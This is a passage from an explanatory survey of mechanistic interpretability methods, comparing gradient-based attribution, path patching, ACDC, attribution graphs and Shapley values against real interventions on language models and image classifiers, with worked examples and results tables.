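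The other cause, cancellation, does affect MLP neurons. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90 through a later layer, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the derivatives through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 32-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, which raises the average from 0.01 to about 0.04. This is still too low but may move the neuron into the part of the list that researchers test. The average gives only the effect's size, so researchers need a real intervention to determine its sign.

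Kramár and colleagues tested this correction on Pythia-12B, an open language model, using a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a second prompt about Beijing. The correction greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which suggests cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third had no direct effect, so its underestimate must have had a different cause, perhaps cancellation between indirect routes. Averaging over many prompts reduces the benefit of the correction, because a neuron's effects rarely cancel on all of them.

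### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, the method in *RelP* (2025), also uses one backward pass but replaces some of the derivatives with simpler rules. Arora and colleagues apply these rules to Llama models as follows:

- In the activation function x · sigmoid(x), treat sigmoid(x) as a constant.
- When the model divides the residual stream by its size, treat the size as a constant.
- Treat the attention weights as constants.
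- Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, halve the derivative for each.

The first rule helps where the activation function is flat. At x = −1.28, the function reaches its minimum of −0.28 and its slope is 0. The ordinary estimate therefore predicts no change when x is set to zero, but the output actually rises by 0.28. Holding sigmoid(x) at 0.218 makes the slope 0.218, which gives exactly the right estimate.

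Other rules can move the estimate away from the effect of an intervention. In the earlier example of self-repair through normalisation, removing a component lowered the logit by only 0.08 because the stream also shrank. A rule that treats the stream's size as a constant gives an estimated drop of 0.3. The halving rule is meant to make the scores add up to the output, not to estimate the effects of interventions. If the output is 2 × 3 = 6, zeroing either factor removes all 6, but relevance patching gives each factor a score of 3.

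The table gives the compute needed to score 524,288 neurons in a 32-layer model on one pair of prompts, changing each neuron at all tokens at once.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Real intervention on each neuron | 524,290 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance patching | 2 | 1 |
| AtP* (without the attention correction) | 2 | 33 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points, neurons moved together | 12 | 10 |
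| Integrated gradients, 10 points, neurons moved separately | 5.2 million | 5.2 million |

### How closely the estimates match real interventions

An estimate can rank most components correctly and still misrank the most important ones, so agreement needs to be measured separately for the full ranking and for the top components.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with real patching, mainly on attention heads. Over all heads, they report Kendall correlations between the two methods' rankings from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B with factual prompts. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the two rankings therefore agreed on about 68% to 86% of pairs.

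The error at the top of the list is the average error in the estimated effects of the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The table includes a correction that uses the second derivative to account for the curve's bend.

| Model and task | Prompts | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
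| GPT-2, indirect objects | 100 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 50 | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 280 | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 55 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 55 | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

Gemma-2-2B on facts has the best overall ranking that Zhang and Wang report, but its top five estimates are off by half the range. Important components can be missing even when the top of the ranking is mostly right. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, the top 20 heads by attribution patching included 95% of the true top 20 but missed a head already known to detect repeated names, which ranked 7th by real effect and 27th by estimate.

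Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, rather than to the changed component's own nonlinearity. This explains why corrections based only on a neuron's own activation function do badly. However, their correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes for every component, which is more computation than the intervention it approximates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that one correction took about as long as 15 exact measurements, though they batched the exact measurements and ran the corrections one by one. A researcher who doubts an estimate is therefore usually better off running the intervention.

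The first-order estimate does much better on individual MLP neurons. Zhang and colleagues patched all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B, using 30 groups of prompts per task. They then divided the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute real effects.

| Task | Error of attribution patching | Time per layer, estimated | Time per layer, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 1.5% | 0.29 s | 125 s |
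| Facts | 1.8% | 0.28 s | 53 s |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.4% | 0.29 s | 69 s |

A single neuron usually changes the model less than a whole head does, so the straight-line approximation tends to have a smaller error for neurons. In Zhang and Wang's study, the second-order correction reduced the error by only 2–7% for neurons measured after the activation function, compared with 56–67% for neurons measured before it. Measuring neurons after the function avoids one source of curvature and takes no extra computation.

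Even with an average error of 1.5%, the estimate could entirely miss a neuron responsible for 1% of a layer's summed effects, which is about 140 times the average neuron's effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore run 256 real interventions per layer. They use 64 on a representative sample of neurons, shift all the untested estimates by the sample's median error, and use the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. This procedure found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Using the same time to test only the neurons with the largest estimates did too, but the sample reduced the average error by a further 17–26%. The shift makes the estimated sizes more accurate but can't change the signed order of the untested neurons, since it adds the same number to all of them.

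*RelP* measures how well estimates from relevance patching and attribution patching correlate with the effects of real patching, using 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma families. Relevance patching correlated more strongly, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks. These components are much larger than neurons, and a correlation over all of them doesn't show which method is better at finding the few with the largest effects.

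### A small set of neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues asked whether a small number of neurons could account for a behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoder features because they believed that behaviour was spread over too many neurons.

Their task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". It had four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The output measure was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. For each pattern, they did the following:

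1. Score every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject.
2. Keep the k highest-scoring neurons and replace all the others with their average activations.
3. Measure the verb preference on 40 new pairs.
4. Do the reverse, replacing the k neurons and keeping the others.

Each neuron is counted separately at each token position. The results are scaled so that 1 is the intact model's preference and 0 is the preference that remains when all the neurons are set to their averages. If the list is both sufficient and necessary, step 3 should give 1 and step 4 should give 0.

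With scores from relevance patching, about 200 neurons came close to both targets. That is under 0.05% of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, even before counting token positions. However, the test replaces only MLP neurons and leaves the attention heads working, so it shows that 200 neurons can do nearly all of the MLP blocks' part of the task, but not that they could do the task without the rest of the model.

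Earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of an MLP block's output vector as "neurons". With integrated gradients, lists of the block's hidden neurons were about 100 times shorter than lists of output coordinates that gave similar results. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages single neurons to have distinct roles, while nothing similar favours individual output coordinates.

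They also compared neurons with features from published sparse autoencoders that had eight times as many features as the stream has coordinates. With integrated gradients, lists of features were still somewhat shorter than lists of neurons. Relevance patching removed this difference, using one backward pass instead of ten. Results on Gemma 2 models and scoring without a second sentence supported the same conclusion. Neurons also have the practical advantage that they leave nothing out. An autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so a list of features may need an extra item for the part that the features miss.

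This is strong evidence that a gradient ranking can pick out a useful group of neurons. Because every test changes many neurons at once, it is weaker evidence that relevance patching estimates single-neuron effects more accurately than integrated gradients. In the five-neuron network, a score that credits h1 and h2 would do better on such a test than the exact single-neuron effects. Arora and colleagues also score the connections between neurons.

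### Steering the steps from Dallas to Austin

In the same paper, Arora and colleagues traced the neurons behind Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers to 50 two-step questions about different cities, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could answer this question by first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling that the capital of Texas is Austin.

For each question, they used relevance patching to attribute the sum of the five highest logits to individual neurons, and kept those responsible for at least 0.5% of it. They excluded 12 neurons by hand. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

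They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top answer. Scaling any group except "state" could change that answer in ways that fitted the group's label. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capital of another state.

They also tested one "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, on all the questions. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. On most questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL where patching one neuron changed the answer as predicted. The results don't conflict, because patching limits a neuron to the value it takes on another prompt, while steering can double its activation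 or set it to zero.

The single-neuron result is more convincing than the group results because it comes from milder changes and many questions. The researchers chose the neurons in each group by their descriptions and then chose a multiplier for the group. A negative multiplier reverses the sign of an activation, which may never happen on ordinary text. Applying the same multipliers to equally active neurons outside the groups would show how much of the effect depends on the choice of neurons.

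Tracing also uses a broad output measure, the sum of the top five logits. A neuron that raises every logit by the same amount increases this sum without changing the probabilities, so a high score doesn't by itself mean that the neuron favours Austin over other answers.

### Neurons for cultural knowledge

A more typical use of gradient scores is to find neurons for a broad ability and check them by ablation. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that help models answer questions about everyday life in 16 countries. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activation. This is a first-order estimate of how much the probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. They counted both the inputs to an MLP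 block's gating function and coordinates inside attention heads as neurons.

They scored neurons on multiple-choice questions about food, work and sport. To remove neurons that help with the multiple-choice format, they subtracted each neuron's score on the same answer options without the question. To remove neurons that merely respond to country names, they excluded the top 1% of neurons on a reading task whose answer is always a country named in the text. They selected less than 1% of all neurons from those that remained.

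The check was to mask the selected neurons and test the models on the questions about education, family and holidays, which were not used in the selection. The table gives accuracy before and after masking. The numbers in brackets are the accuracy after masking the same number of random neurons, averaged over ten random selections.

| Model | Neurons masked | Cultural questions, % correct | CommonsenseQA, % correct |
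|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,087 | 64.2 → 37.9 (63.6) | 79.7 → 75.1 (79.2) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14,273 | 61.4 → 40.0 (62.2) | 80.9 → 79.3 (78.4) |
| Qwen3 14B | 7,340 | 66.0 → 35.8 (65.5) | 81.8 → 75.2 (80.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,268 | 60.2 → 32.2 (57.8) | 76.7 → 52.0 (72.8) |
| phi-4 | 7,447 | 63.9 → 35.1 (63.3) | 80.4 → 70.6 (78.9) |
| Falcon3 10B | 9,282 | 58.0 → 35.5 (57.6) | 79.7 → 71.9 (78.9) |

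Guessing gives 25% accuracy on the cultural questions and 20% on CommonsenseQA, a test of general common sense. Masking the selected neurons brought every model's accuracy on the cultural questions much closer to the guessing rate, while masking random neurons made little difference. Because the topics were new, the selected neurons can't be specific to facts about food, work and sport.

Specificity varies between models. Gemma 3 27B's score on CommonsenseQA barely changed, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 28 points on the cultural questions and 25 on CommonsenseQA. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that some CommonsenseQA questions involve culture, such as which island country is fond of ferrets, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Many of the neurons selected in Llama probably support general knowledge as well.

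For each question, Yamamoto and colleagues score a neuron by its highest estimated effect at any token, but their experiment masks the neuron at all tokens. If a neuron's estimated effect is 3 at one token and −3 at another, it scores 3, although masking it everywhere should change almost nothing. They also compute the score at the gating function's input, where derivatives are less reliable than at its output.

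Masking thousands of neurons together tests the selection as a whole, but it can't show whether the neuron ranked first matters more than the one ranked 8,000th. To test the order, a researcher could mask a few hundred neurons from different parts of the list one at a time and compare each drop in the answer's probability with that neuron's score.

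## Experiments on the connections between components

Even an accurate ranking of neurons doesn't show which neurons influence which. To find out, researchers intervene on connections by changing the signal that one component sends to another, without changing the sender's other outputs.

### Path patching

In an example network with three nodes, component A outputs a, component B reads a and outputs b = −2a, and the output node computes y = 3a + b. On the clean prompt, a is 1, so y = 3 − 2 = 1. On the corrupted prompt, a is 0, so b and y are also 0. The table shows what happens when A's corrupted value replaces its clean value on some or all of its connections.

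| Connection changed | b | y | Effect (clean minus patched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B and A to output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A to output only | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| A to B only | 0 | 3 | −2 |

Ordinary activation patching gives only the first row, the total effect of 1. Path patching also gives the other two rows, which show that A raises the output by 3 directly and lowers it by 2 through B.

A transformer has no separate wire between two attention heads, because every component reads the same residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, gets around this with extra runs:

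1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sending head at its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their clean values. Save what the receiving component would now compute.
3. Run the clean prompt once more with the receiving component set to that saved value, and measure the change in the output.

The MLP blocks recompute in step 2, so the "direct" influence of one head on another includes routes through MLP neurons. Excluding those routes requires freezing the MLP blocks too.

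*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from single connections to whole explanations. An explanation is a claim about which paths from input to output matter. The test feeds the real text into those paths and a different text into all the others, then compares the model's loss (its prediction error) with its original loss. The number of paths doubles with each layer, because a signal can either pass through the layer or skip it. GPT-2 Small has 24 layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, so it has about 17 million paths even without splitting the attention layers into heads.

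The researchers tested a well-known explanation of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" because the name occurred earlier. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, and an induction head in the next layer finds a token marked with the current one and copies it. They used a two-layer model with only attention heads and 100,000 excerpts of web text. On their scale, 100% means that the explanation reproduces the model's loss on every token, and 0% means that it does no better than ignoring the induction heads.

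| Part of the induction heads' input | Standard account | With more first-layer paths |
|---|---|---|
| What they look for | 49% | 73% |
| What they match it against | 53% | 56% |
| What they copy | 64% | 86% |
| All three together | 28% | 49% |

The paths in the standard account are real, but the account omits most of what the induction heads respond to on ordinary text. Adding paths through the other first-layer heads accounted for more of the effect, but about half of it was still missing.

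### ACDC

Path patching tests an explanation that somebody already has. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for one. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with every possible edge and deletes the unnecessary ones, as PC does, but it decides by intervening in the network instead of testing recorded activations for independence:

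1. Choose a set of clean prompts, a set of corrupted prompts and a threshold τ.
2. Start at the output and visit the components in order, back towards the input.
3. For each edge into a component, replace the signal with its value from the corrupted run. Keep the signals on all previously deleted edges corrupted as well.
4. Measure how far the output probabilities are from those of the intact model. If the distance grows by less than τ, delete the edge for good.

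The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions are identical.

In one experiment, GPT-2 Small completed sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where a sensible answer is a number above 17. The corrupted prompts had start years ending in 01. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. The version of that circuit that Conmy and colleagues used for comparison has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of it.

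That run used the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones instead of KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01585. Conmy and colleagues also scored ACDC over a range of thresholds by how well it separated the edges of circuits that people had found by hand from other edges, where a perfect score is 1 and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Task | KL divergence | The task's own measure | KL divergence, with zeros as replacement |
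|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Indirect objects | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The measure used to obtain the 68-edge result did no better than chance on the Greater-Than task across the whole range of thresholds, so the result depends on choosing a good threshold.

The threshold also changes the size of the circuit and whether it works. In the documentation task, a small model has to continue a description of a Python function with the right argument name. The logit difference below compares the right name with wrong ones.

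| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

With the higher threshold, ACDC found nearly the same circuit as the human researchers, but both circuits favour a wrong name on average. ACDC compares each deletion with the current circuit, so losses can build up. A thousand deletions that each add 0.01 to the divergence would add 10 altogether, though none would reach a threshold of 0.015.

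The order in which ACDC visits attention heads also affects its results. The heads in a layer are numbered arbitrarily, and on the induction task Conmy and colleagues got better results when ACDC visited them in increasing numerical order, although they used decreasing order elsewhere.

In the five-neuron network, the circuit ACDC finds depends on the order in which it tests the arrows. Suppose it tests the arrows into y at x = 1, replaces signals with their values at x = 0, and measures the distance of y from its clean value of 1. With a threshold of 0.5 and the order h1 to h5, ACDC deletes h1, because h2 keeps y at 1. It keeps h2, because deleting that as well would lower y to 0. It also keeps h3 and h4, because deleting either alone would move y by 5, and it deletes h5. In the opposite order, it keeps h1 and deletes h2. Both circuits reproduce the output, which is an improvement on the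 single-neuron ranking, but neither shows that h1 and h2 are redundant, and both keep the useless pair h3 and h4. With a threshold of 2, ACDC deletes both h1 and h2, and the remaining circuit outputs 0 for either input. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC also missed redundancy in a toy transformer, where it kept only one of two heads even though either was enough.

### Fast substitutes for ACDC

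ACDC reruns the model on the prompts for every edge it tests. This is practical for edges between attention heads and MLP blocks, but Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. At a thousand tests per second, testing each pair once would take more than three years.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the interventions with gradient estimates. Edge attribution patching scores the edge from u to v as

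score(u → v) = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (slope of the measure with respect to the input of v)

Both factors are vectors, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. As with neurons, computing the scores takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Edge attribution patching matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, possibly because it scores each edge in the intact model, while ACDC's result for each edge depends on earlier deletions. Yet its scores were poor estimates of the effects of real interventions. On the documentation task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and overstated them about twofold. Using the gradient scores to remove most edges with little computation, then testing the rest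 with ACDC, worked better than edge attribution patching alone.

Edge attribution patching can't use KL divergence as its metric, because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the slope there is zero and every edge scores zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid this by averaging the slopes over five blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. They call this version EAP-IG, after integrated gradients.

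They also measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remained after they corrupted every edge outside the circuit, instead of counting shared components. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as those from the plain version, even though both shared most of their components with circuits found by real interventions. Circuits built from real single-edge interventions were sometimes more faithful than either. Researchers still use EAP-IG. For example, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applies it to find the connections behind language models' overstated confidence in their answers.

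### Cutting weights in image classifiers

Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, intervene on the network's weights. Starting at the output for one image class, they set the weight from each node in the last hidden layer to zero, one node at a time. They record the change in the class score over many images and run a z-test to check whether the average change could plausibly be zero. They label a node necessary if cutting its connection significantly lowers the score (at the 5% level), and noisy if cutting it raises the score. They then move back one layer, cut each node's connections to the necessary nodes, and repeat the test.

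They applied this to LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and to four larger classifiers, including ResNet18 and ConvNeXt. For the digit 3, eight nodes in LeNet's second convolution layer passed the test. In the larger networks, masking less than 20% of the top-ranked neurons in each layer sharply reduced accuracy on the class in question, averaged over ten classes. The drop was clearest in the smaller of these networks. They didn't compare this with masking the same number of random neurons, and the reported accuracies don't show whether accuracy on other classes fell just as much.

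The z-test is a weak filter when there are many images. If cutting a connection changes the score by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the z-value is about 0.3 with 1,000 images and 3.2 with 100,000. The same tiny effect passes the test only with the larger sample. In the last layer of ResNet18, cutting a connection lowers the class score by exactly the weight times the node's activation, and these activations are never negative. So with enough images, every node that has a positive weight and is sometimes active will pass.

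Ahmad and colleagues tested stability in 1,000 runs by weakening the connections by different amounts instead of cutting them. They report that 98% to 100% of the nodes appeared in every run. But if the score changes roughly in proportion to the signal, weakening a connection less shrinks the average change and its spread by the same factor, so the z-value stays about the same. Repeating the procedure on different images would be a harder test.

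They also improved accuracy on some classes by masking noisy connections, without retraining. Removing signals that count against "wolf" makes a network predict "wolf" more often, which raises its accuracy on pictures of wolves. To show that masking repairs the model, they would also need to check that it doesn't cause more dogs to be misclassified as wolves.

### Sparse feature circuits

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a graph of them hard to read. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use sparse autoencoder features as the nodes instead. They write each activation vector as

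activation = (sum of active features) + constant + error

and treat both the features and the error as parts of the model. Keeping the error means that the model's output doesn't change. They estimate each node's effect with integrated gradients, keep the nodes above a threshold, and then do the same for the edges between them.

On subject-verb agreement, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so for Gemma-2-2B. When the nodes were neurons, it took around 1,500 and 50,000 respectively to reach even half of the performance. This difference is partly because the paper's "neurons" include coordinates of output vectors, and many more of these are needed than MLP hidden neurons. Each error node is also a whole vector, which can carry much more information than one neuron, and removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the models. The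 test also left the first third of each circuit intact, because early components respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

The edges show how the nodes interact, which a list of nodes can't. In sentences that begin like "The girls that the teacher sees", some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the inserted clause and carry the subject's number past it. But Marks and colleagues base this description on circuits small enough to annotate by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each circuit preserves only 21% of the model's performance.

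They also took a classifier trained on data where gender perfectly predicted profession and removed features that a person judged irrelevant to the profession. The classifier then generalised better.

### Attribution graphs

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input using a few active features, so it describes what the block does to the vector it receives, whereas an autoencoder only rebuilds that vector. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, use *cross-layer* transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

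To explain the answer to one prompt, they build a copy of the model in which features replace the MLP neurons. They add error terms so that the copy matches the original exactly on that prompt, and they freeze the attention weights and the normalisation. All direct influence between features is then linear, and the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

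The edges into t, including those from the error terms and the prompt's tokens, add up to t's input. A feature switches on only when its input passes a threshold, so an edge can differ from the effect of an intervention. For example, if the input is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, t outputs 0.6. Removing a source whose edge is 0.2 lowers the input to 0.4, so t outputs 0 and its activation falls by 0.6.

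The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. People then group similar features by hand. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The simplified graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for their first letters, to a group of features labelled "say DAG".

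### How Anthropic checked its graphs

The copy matches the original on the chosen prompt by construction, so the match isn't evidence that both work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. They describe the results as generally consistent qualitatively, with some deviations. Agreement about which features rise or fall doesn't establish that the graph's edges have the right sizes.

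They also ran the copy without error terms or frozen attention. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model then predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers chose cases where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

A matching prediction doesn't make a graph understandable. According to Knowledge Atlas, a website of research notes, only about 25% of prompts give satisfying insight. This figure is second-hand, and the site doesn't give the number of prompts or define "satisfying". Most graphs are probably hard to interpret, but the exact share is uncertain.

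Frozen attention is one source of failure. The graph shows what information a head moved between tokens, but not why the head attended to those tokens. In the graph for the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by influencing where heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

### What changed after the first graphs

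Anthropic addressed the attention problem within months. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention weights in terms of interactions between features and add the results to the graphs.

Other researchers then made the method easier to use and applied it to new kinds of models. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes graphs and lets users set features to chosen values to test them, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs for a Gemma model that reads both images and text, though human experts still pick the final circuit out of each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same kind of tracing to an image generator, FLUX.1 schnell. In all six of its comparisons, transcoders, which make the connections traceable,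 were about as accurate as autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurate.

A bigger change in 2026 was that researchers such as Arora and colleagues returned to neurons, which need no extra training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further and argues that many transcoder features are really individual neurons. It scores graphs by the share of influence on the output that flows through known units rather than error terms. At 10 to 100 active units, the published Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than MLP blocks cut down to a similar number of active neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The full set of neurons scores a perfect 1 because it leaves no error.

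The paper also builds a neuron graph for expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B. Another language model filtered the candidate neurons, keeping only those that seemed related to apology or distress. Such a filter makes a graph easier to read, but it can remove important neurons that have no obvious meaning.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses gradient scores only to choose candidates, then tests them by intervention. In Pythia-1B, this reduced 1,024 candidate neurons to a circuit of 18, all of which ranked in the top 35 by both relevance patching and integrated gradients. The scores depend on whether they include influence that passes through later MLP blocks. If they do, the same effect can be counted for both an early neuron and the later one it acts through. The rankings with and without this influence shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, but only 356 of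 their top 1,024.

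## Experiments on groups of neurons

Most of the methods described so far score each neuron or connection separately. But a behaviour depends on many neurons at once, so the scores help to explain it only if they predict what happens when a researcher changes several neurons together. The simplest prediction is that the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

### Interaction, redundancy and cancellation

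Write Δ(S) for the effect of ablating a set of neurons S, measured as before by subtracting the ablated output from the clean one. The interaction between neurons a and b is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for:

I(a, b) = Δ(a and b) − Δ(a) − Δ(b)

The table shows four ways in which two neurons can combine. Both output 1, and an ablation sets them to 0.

| Relation | Output | Effect of removing a | Effect of removing b | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
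|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Redundant | min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both needed | a · b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cancelling | 5a − 5b | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Redundancy and cancellation both make single-neuron rankings misleading, but only redundancy makes the joint effect differ from the sum of the individual effects. In the five-neuron network, a search for interactions would find h1 and h2, whose interaction is 1. It would miss h3 and h4, because their effects of 5 and −5 add up to their joint effect of 0. To find that pair, a researcher has to look for large effects of opposite sign whose sum is small.

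Testing every pair can still miss redundancy among three or more neurons. If neurons a, b and c each have activation 1 and the output is min(1, a + b + c), removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so all the single effects and pairwise interactions are 0. Removing all three lowers the output from 1 to 0.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. To apply them to neurons, a researcher ablates every neuron and then restores them one at a time in a random order, recording how much the output changes at each step. A neuron's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

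φ(n) = average over orders of [output with n and the neurons before it − output with only the neurons before it]

In the five-neuron network at x = 1, restoring h1 raises the output by 1 if h2 is still ablated and by 0 if h2 has already been restored. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so h1 has a value of 0.5, and so does h2. Restoring h3 always adds 5, restoring h4 always subtracts 5, and restoring h5 never changes the output. The values 0.5, 0.5, 5, −5 and 0 add up to 1, which is the difference between the output with all neurons intact and the output with all of them ablated. The values add up to this difference in any network, because every order starts with all neurons ablated and ends with all of them restored.

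Shapley values therefore solve the redundancy problem, since h1 and h2 now rank above h5, but not the cancellation problem. Neuron h3 contributes 5 whichever other neurons are present, so averaging over groups can't reduce its contribution, and h3 and h4 still rank first. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which presents a framework for testing neural networks, labels a neuron "excitable" if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1 on the output, the only excitable neuron here would be h3.

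A single number also can't show how a neuron interacts with others. A value of 0.5 could belong to a neuron that always adds 0.5, or to one like h1 that adds either 1 or nothing.

Computing exact values requires the output for every possible group of neurons, so researchers estimate them from a sample of orders. One order takes about as many runs as a complete single-neuron ranking, or 524,288 per prompt for the 32-layer model described earlier. A neuron like h1, whose contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability, needs about 100 orders for a standard error of 0.05. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) proposed an adaptive algorithm to make the estimation more efficient. They used it to look for neurons responsible for predictions biased against minorities and for neurons vulnerable to attacks. They recommend combining the scores with other tools.

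Shapley values have another weakness as explanations of an intact model. On average, half of the other neurons are missing when a neuron is restored. A language model in that state may produce nonsense, and a neuron's effect on such output is poor evidence of what the neuron does in normal use.

### Eighteen neurons for *The Lion King*

Experiments on real models usually start from a group of neurons that someone has already chosen. Nick Cammarata's 2026 essay *Neural networks are already clean*, published with the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that many individual MLP neurons are already interpretable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes one of the essay's demonstrations. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the villain. After 18 "Lion King" neurons found in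 an attribution graph are removed, it answers "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

This is good evidence that the group matters. But according to Yavuz, the essay doesn't report how the group's size was chosen, what replaced the activations, or how smaller parts of the group behave. Perhaps four of these neurons, or four different ones, would have been enough.

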